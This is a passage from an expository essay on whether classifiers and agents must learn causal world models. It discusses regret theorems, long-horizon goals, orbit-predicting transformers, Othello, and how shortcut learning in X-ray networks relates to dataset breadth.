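A colour-only classifier that receives information about the swap can reverse its answers. When every picture is red, colour gives it no information about the class, so it gets 50 per cent where 75 is possible, a regret of 25 percentage points. An observer could learn from its behaviour how colour depends on class, but nothing about shape. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result: an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret rule for any such change. So a classifier with this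 much regret either lacks an accurate causal model or doesn't use it.

The training data can't supply the missing knowledge, because different causal stories fit the same data. Suppose the pictures show plants, and the shape is that of the leaves. The colour could be that of the flowers, which the species determines, or that of the soil, which determines which species can grow. Both stories can produce exactly the noisy-shape distribution. But if every flower is dyed red, the species stay the same, so the best classifier goes by the leaves. If red soil is laid everywhere, different plants grow, so the best classifier answers A every time and is right 90 per cent of the time.

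Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem. In general, no amount of data from the training distribution solves it without further assumptions. Unlabelled pictures from the changed distribution could help. In the plant example, half the leaves would have the shape typical of A after the dyeing, compared with 70 per cent after the change of soil.

### Knowing what has changed

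The theorems assume that the predictor knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to judge the patients' risks without retraining. This is easier than coping with an unknown change, so coping with an unknown change requires at least the same knowledge.

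An ordinary classifier has no input through which to receive this information. It gives the same answer to a green picture with a leaf typical of A whether or not someone has swapped the colours, although the best answer is B before the swap and A after it. A fixed rule that follows shape has the same problem when someone swaps the shapes. No fixed rule from pictures to labels can have low regret after every one of these changes, so the theorems don't apply to an ordinary classifier, whichever cue it uses.

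They also assume that the predictor already copes with the changes. They show what such a predictor must encode, but not that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did much worse in Indiana when it had learned to rely on the hospital, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition and its failure isn't evidence against it.

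*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption but keeps the second. The agent acts over many steps in one of several domains. It isn't told which one, and has only its memory of what it has seen and done so far to go on. If two domains require different actions in the same situation, and the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory when it reaches that situation must differ between the domains.

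They also calculate how much the memory contents must differ between the two domains. Suppose that the agent always reaches the situation, that the right action there is worth at least 0.5 more than any wrong one, and that the agent loses at most 0.05 in each domain compared with the best policy. If we ignore the discounting of later rewards, the two distributions of memory contents must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Someone who could read only the memory could then name the domain at least 90 per cent of the time, if both domains were equally likely.

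For the coloured pictures, this difference could be a single bit that records whether someone has swapped the colours, which is far less than a model of how the pictures arise. Yamin and colleagues get a model only by also requiring that the memory be good enough to estimate the value of many *probe* goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state. One can then decode approximate probabilities for the next state from the memory, largely because this condition already requires the memory to support those predictions.

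### Goals that take many steps

Another way to make a test harder is to keep the same environment and give the agent long tasks. Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent's goals are made up of sequences of sub-goals, and the *depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. A failure rate of δ means that the agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

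By their Theorem 1, an observer can estimate the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, just by seeing how the agent responds to different goals. The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 101 and no failures, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent whose chance of success may be as low as 1 per cent of the best possible would need a depth of 10,001 for the same guarantee. The bound is loose for rare events. With a depth of 101 and no failures, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.001 could be off by 0.0045, more than four times the true value, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

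In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on what happens when it tries the action 50 times. It wins the first if the transition occurs at most k times, and the second if the transition occurs more than k times. It must commit to one bet with its first move. As k rises from 0 to 50, a perfect agent switches from the second bet to the first near the typical number of successes, which is 25 when the transition's probability p is 0.5. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of p.

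Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals that required up to 50 repetitions, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. However, the agents already contained an explicit model, which they had learned from experience and used to plan. The experiment shows that an outsider can extract such a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model develop one.

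### Why labelling is different

The guarantee does not hold for agents that aim only at what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the choices of such an agent, even if it is optimal, put no limit on any transition probability. Its choice may show that one action is more likely than another to reach the goal, but the two probabilities could be 2 and 1 per cent or 99 and 98. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

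Labelling examples is an immediate task in this sense. When a network labels an X-ray "pneumonia", the label doesn't affect which X-ray comes next, so the best policy for a million X-rays is to give the best answer to each one separately. Richens and Everitt likewise treat all standard classification and regression as tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment. They include generative tasks whose outputs don't enter the training set, which would cover a network that learns to predict the next word of stored text. Labelling could stop being an immediate task if a hospital used the network's answers to decide whom to scan again and then trained it on the new scans.

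Theorem 2 doesn't fully settle the matter for classifiers. It assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a classifier can't observe the label. It also concerns chosen actions, whereas a network trained with log-loss outputs probabilities. To do this well, the network must encode p(y | x), but it still doesn't need to model what would happen if someone moved the metal token. A wide range of interventions could force a labelling network to model this, but long tasks can't, because labelling has no long tasks.

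An agent with a single simple objective may still need to know about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information the best policy for one reward gives about an environment. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ fixed policies. If we know nothing about the environment beforehand, each policy is equally likely to be best, because relabelling the actions turns one case into another. Learning which policy is best therefore gives n log₂ m bits about the environment, whatever the reward, as long as some states are worth more than others.

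For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, while a full description requires 1,900 separate probabilities. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because knowing the best action in each state from an optimal policy can rule out most environments without limiting any single probability. For the two-cue pictures, the same count gives the 4 bits needed to identify one of the 16 rules.

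### The structure that the tests probe

The results of Richens and Everitt, and those of Richens and colleagues, require good performance in the worst case, but training usually rewards average performance. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average over a given family of goals, including agents that choose partly at random.

The argument again relies on bets between two options. If one option wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40, an agent that always chooses the worse one loses a third of the achievable success. An agent that loses only 1 per cent can therefore choose the worse one at most 3 per cent of the time. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, an agent with the same loss can choose the worse one about a quarter of the time. Good average performance thus requires an agent to distinguish situations when the difference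 matters to the bets, but hardly constrains it when the difference is slight.

Nayebi concludes that selection produces only the internal structure that the tests probe. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that none of its goals distinguish. When goals look only one step ahead, the agent needs no accurate world model, which Nayebi identifies as the old weakness of the good regulator theorem. Perfect performance on all the long goals determines how likely each outcome is after each action, but generally not what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently.

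This is close to what Wentworth's games imply, and it fits the dataset reading, since the pneumonia network was tested during training only on X-rays from the pool. Using averages makes Nayebi's theorem more like ordinary training but weakens what it can show a network must model. A network that fails on a rare group, such as CelebA's blond men, loses very little average accuracy. Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments avoids this problem by weighting every transition equally, whereas the weights in a dataset depend on what its makers happened to collect.

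### A network trained on orbits

If narrow tests produce narrow models, a broad enough dataset might produce a model of the world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by simulating 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and turning each into a sequence of planetary positions. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

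To test whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If it already represented the masses, distances and velocities, a few examples should have been enough. But after training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers implied. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical. Three didn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler predictor the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

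The comparison puts the transformer at a slight disadvantage, because the simpler predictor was given the planets' masses and the positions contained almost no information about them. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The lack of mass information can't explain why distances are missing from the formulas, however. If the network had learned how gravity weakens with distance and lacked only the masses, the formulas should still have shown the weakening.

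So the network almost certainly hadn't learned Newton's law in a form that it could apply to new problems. It could still have been right about its dataset. Without other planets to disturb it, each planet follows an ellipse, and Kepler could predict such orbits long before Newton explained them. A network that merely continued ellipses could have predicted every orbit in the 10 million solar systems. It would have failed only if the data had included something like a passing star or a rocket firing its engine.

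Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move, and the predicted move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The original task required only the next move, and the network was given all the earlier moves each time, so it had little need to keep track of the board itself.

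Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's design was at fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network began training without information about which bins were adjacent, and it never fully learned this. In its internal representation of the bins, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. More data helped, but in Liu and colleagues' small experiments, keeping the representation equally good after doubling the number of bins took about 2.2 times as much data.

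They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for its own small errors. What it learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but with only the most recent positions, its internal representations contained the gravitational forces, as in Newton's account. Their data were narrower than Vafa and colleagues', with one planet per system and the same central mass throughout. The change in design therefore achieved what training on 10 million solar systems had not, which counts against the idea that a network's model depends only on its dataset.

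### Random actions and rearranged rooms

The variety in a dataset can also come from deliberate experiments. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained networks to predict the next state in three simulated tasks that several agents perform together. The agents have to open a red door and then a blue one in the first task, steer around each other to reach their goals in the second, and pass each other in a corridor too narrow for both in the third. Expert agents supplied the training data, but random actions replaced a share of theirs that ranged from 1 to 99 per cent.

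An expert moves for a reason that may also affect what the other agents do, so a network can confuse the effect of a move with the circumstances that usually accompany it. A random move has no such reason, which makes it an intervention. As the share of random actions rose, the networks got better at predicting what happened when agents followed hostile policies, which were very different from those in the training data. On the steering task, the error fell by up to a factor of 100. Some networks also received a causal graph inferred from the data, but in these tests they did no better than a network without one at the same share of random actions.

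Ghosh then tested the networks, without further training, on seven altered layouts and divided each network's error by its error on the original layout. On the three layouts that rearranged the space, the median ratio was 1.9 for networks trained on 1 per cent random actions and 5.3 for those trained on 99 per cent. The network trained on the larger share of random actions had the higher ratio in 93 per cent of 96 paired comparisons. When only the rule for moving between states changed, the ratio stayed near 1.0 at every share. Ghosh concludes that random actions teach a network how things move within one geometry but don't prepare it for another.

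The ratio can rise even if a network improves everywhere, as long as it improves more on the original layout, so the figures don't show that random actions made predictions on the new layouts worse in absolute terms. The ratio near 1.0 is puzzling, because a network that had learned the old rule should be wrong wherever the new one applies. Perhaps the new rule seldom applied. It seems clear that varying the actions helped much less with new layouts than with new policies.

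### Whether breadth is enough

A hopeful reading of these results is that broad enough training keeps networks from relying on shortcuts. Richens and Everitt argue that training an agent to do well across many environments favors learning a causal model, since the agent can't do well in all of them without one. The hostile-policy results also suggest this. A network that relies on a shortcut has a higher loss wherever the shortcut fails in the training data, and enough such failures should leave only features that work everywhere.

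A sceptic could reply that a broader dataset is still limited. If Zech and colleagues had pooled X-rays from a hundred hospitals, the best predictor would still use the hospital an image came from wherever the rate of disease or the standard of labelling differed. The 10 million solar systems varied in many ways, but every planet in them moved undisturbed around its sun. Ghosh's random actions covered almost everything the agents could do, but the rooms never changed.

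The causal theorems also require a very large range of changes. A variable with two values can be left alone, reversed, or fixed at either value, which makes four local interventions. Class, shape and colour therefore allow 64 combinations, and ten such variables allow more than a million, not counting mixtures. The proof doesn't need all of these, but no collection of photographs comes close to covering even the ones it uses.

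The sceptic is right that more data of the same kind won't help, but some additions help much more than others. If a coin toss had decided which patients got a metal token, the token would have carried no information about the hospital or the disease, and the best predictor of that dataset would have ignored it. A network that learned this would still be modelling only its dataset, but its model would also be right about tokens in Indiana, because the coin toss would have removed the link that doesn't hold there. A thousand more X-rays from each hospital, with the tokens where the technicians usually put them, would have given the network more evidence for a link that fails outside those hospitals.
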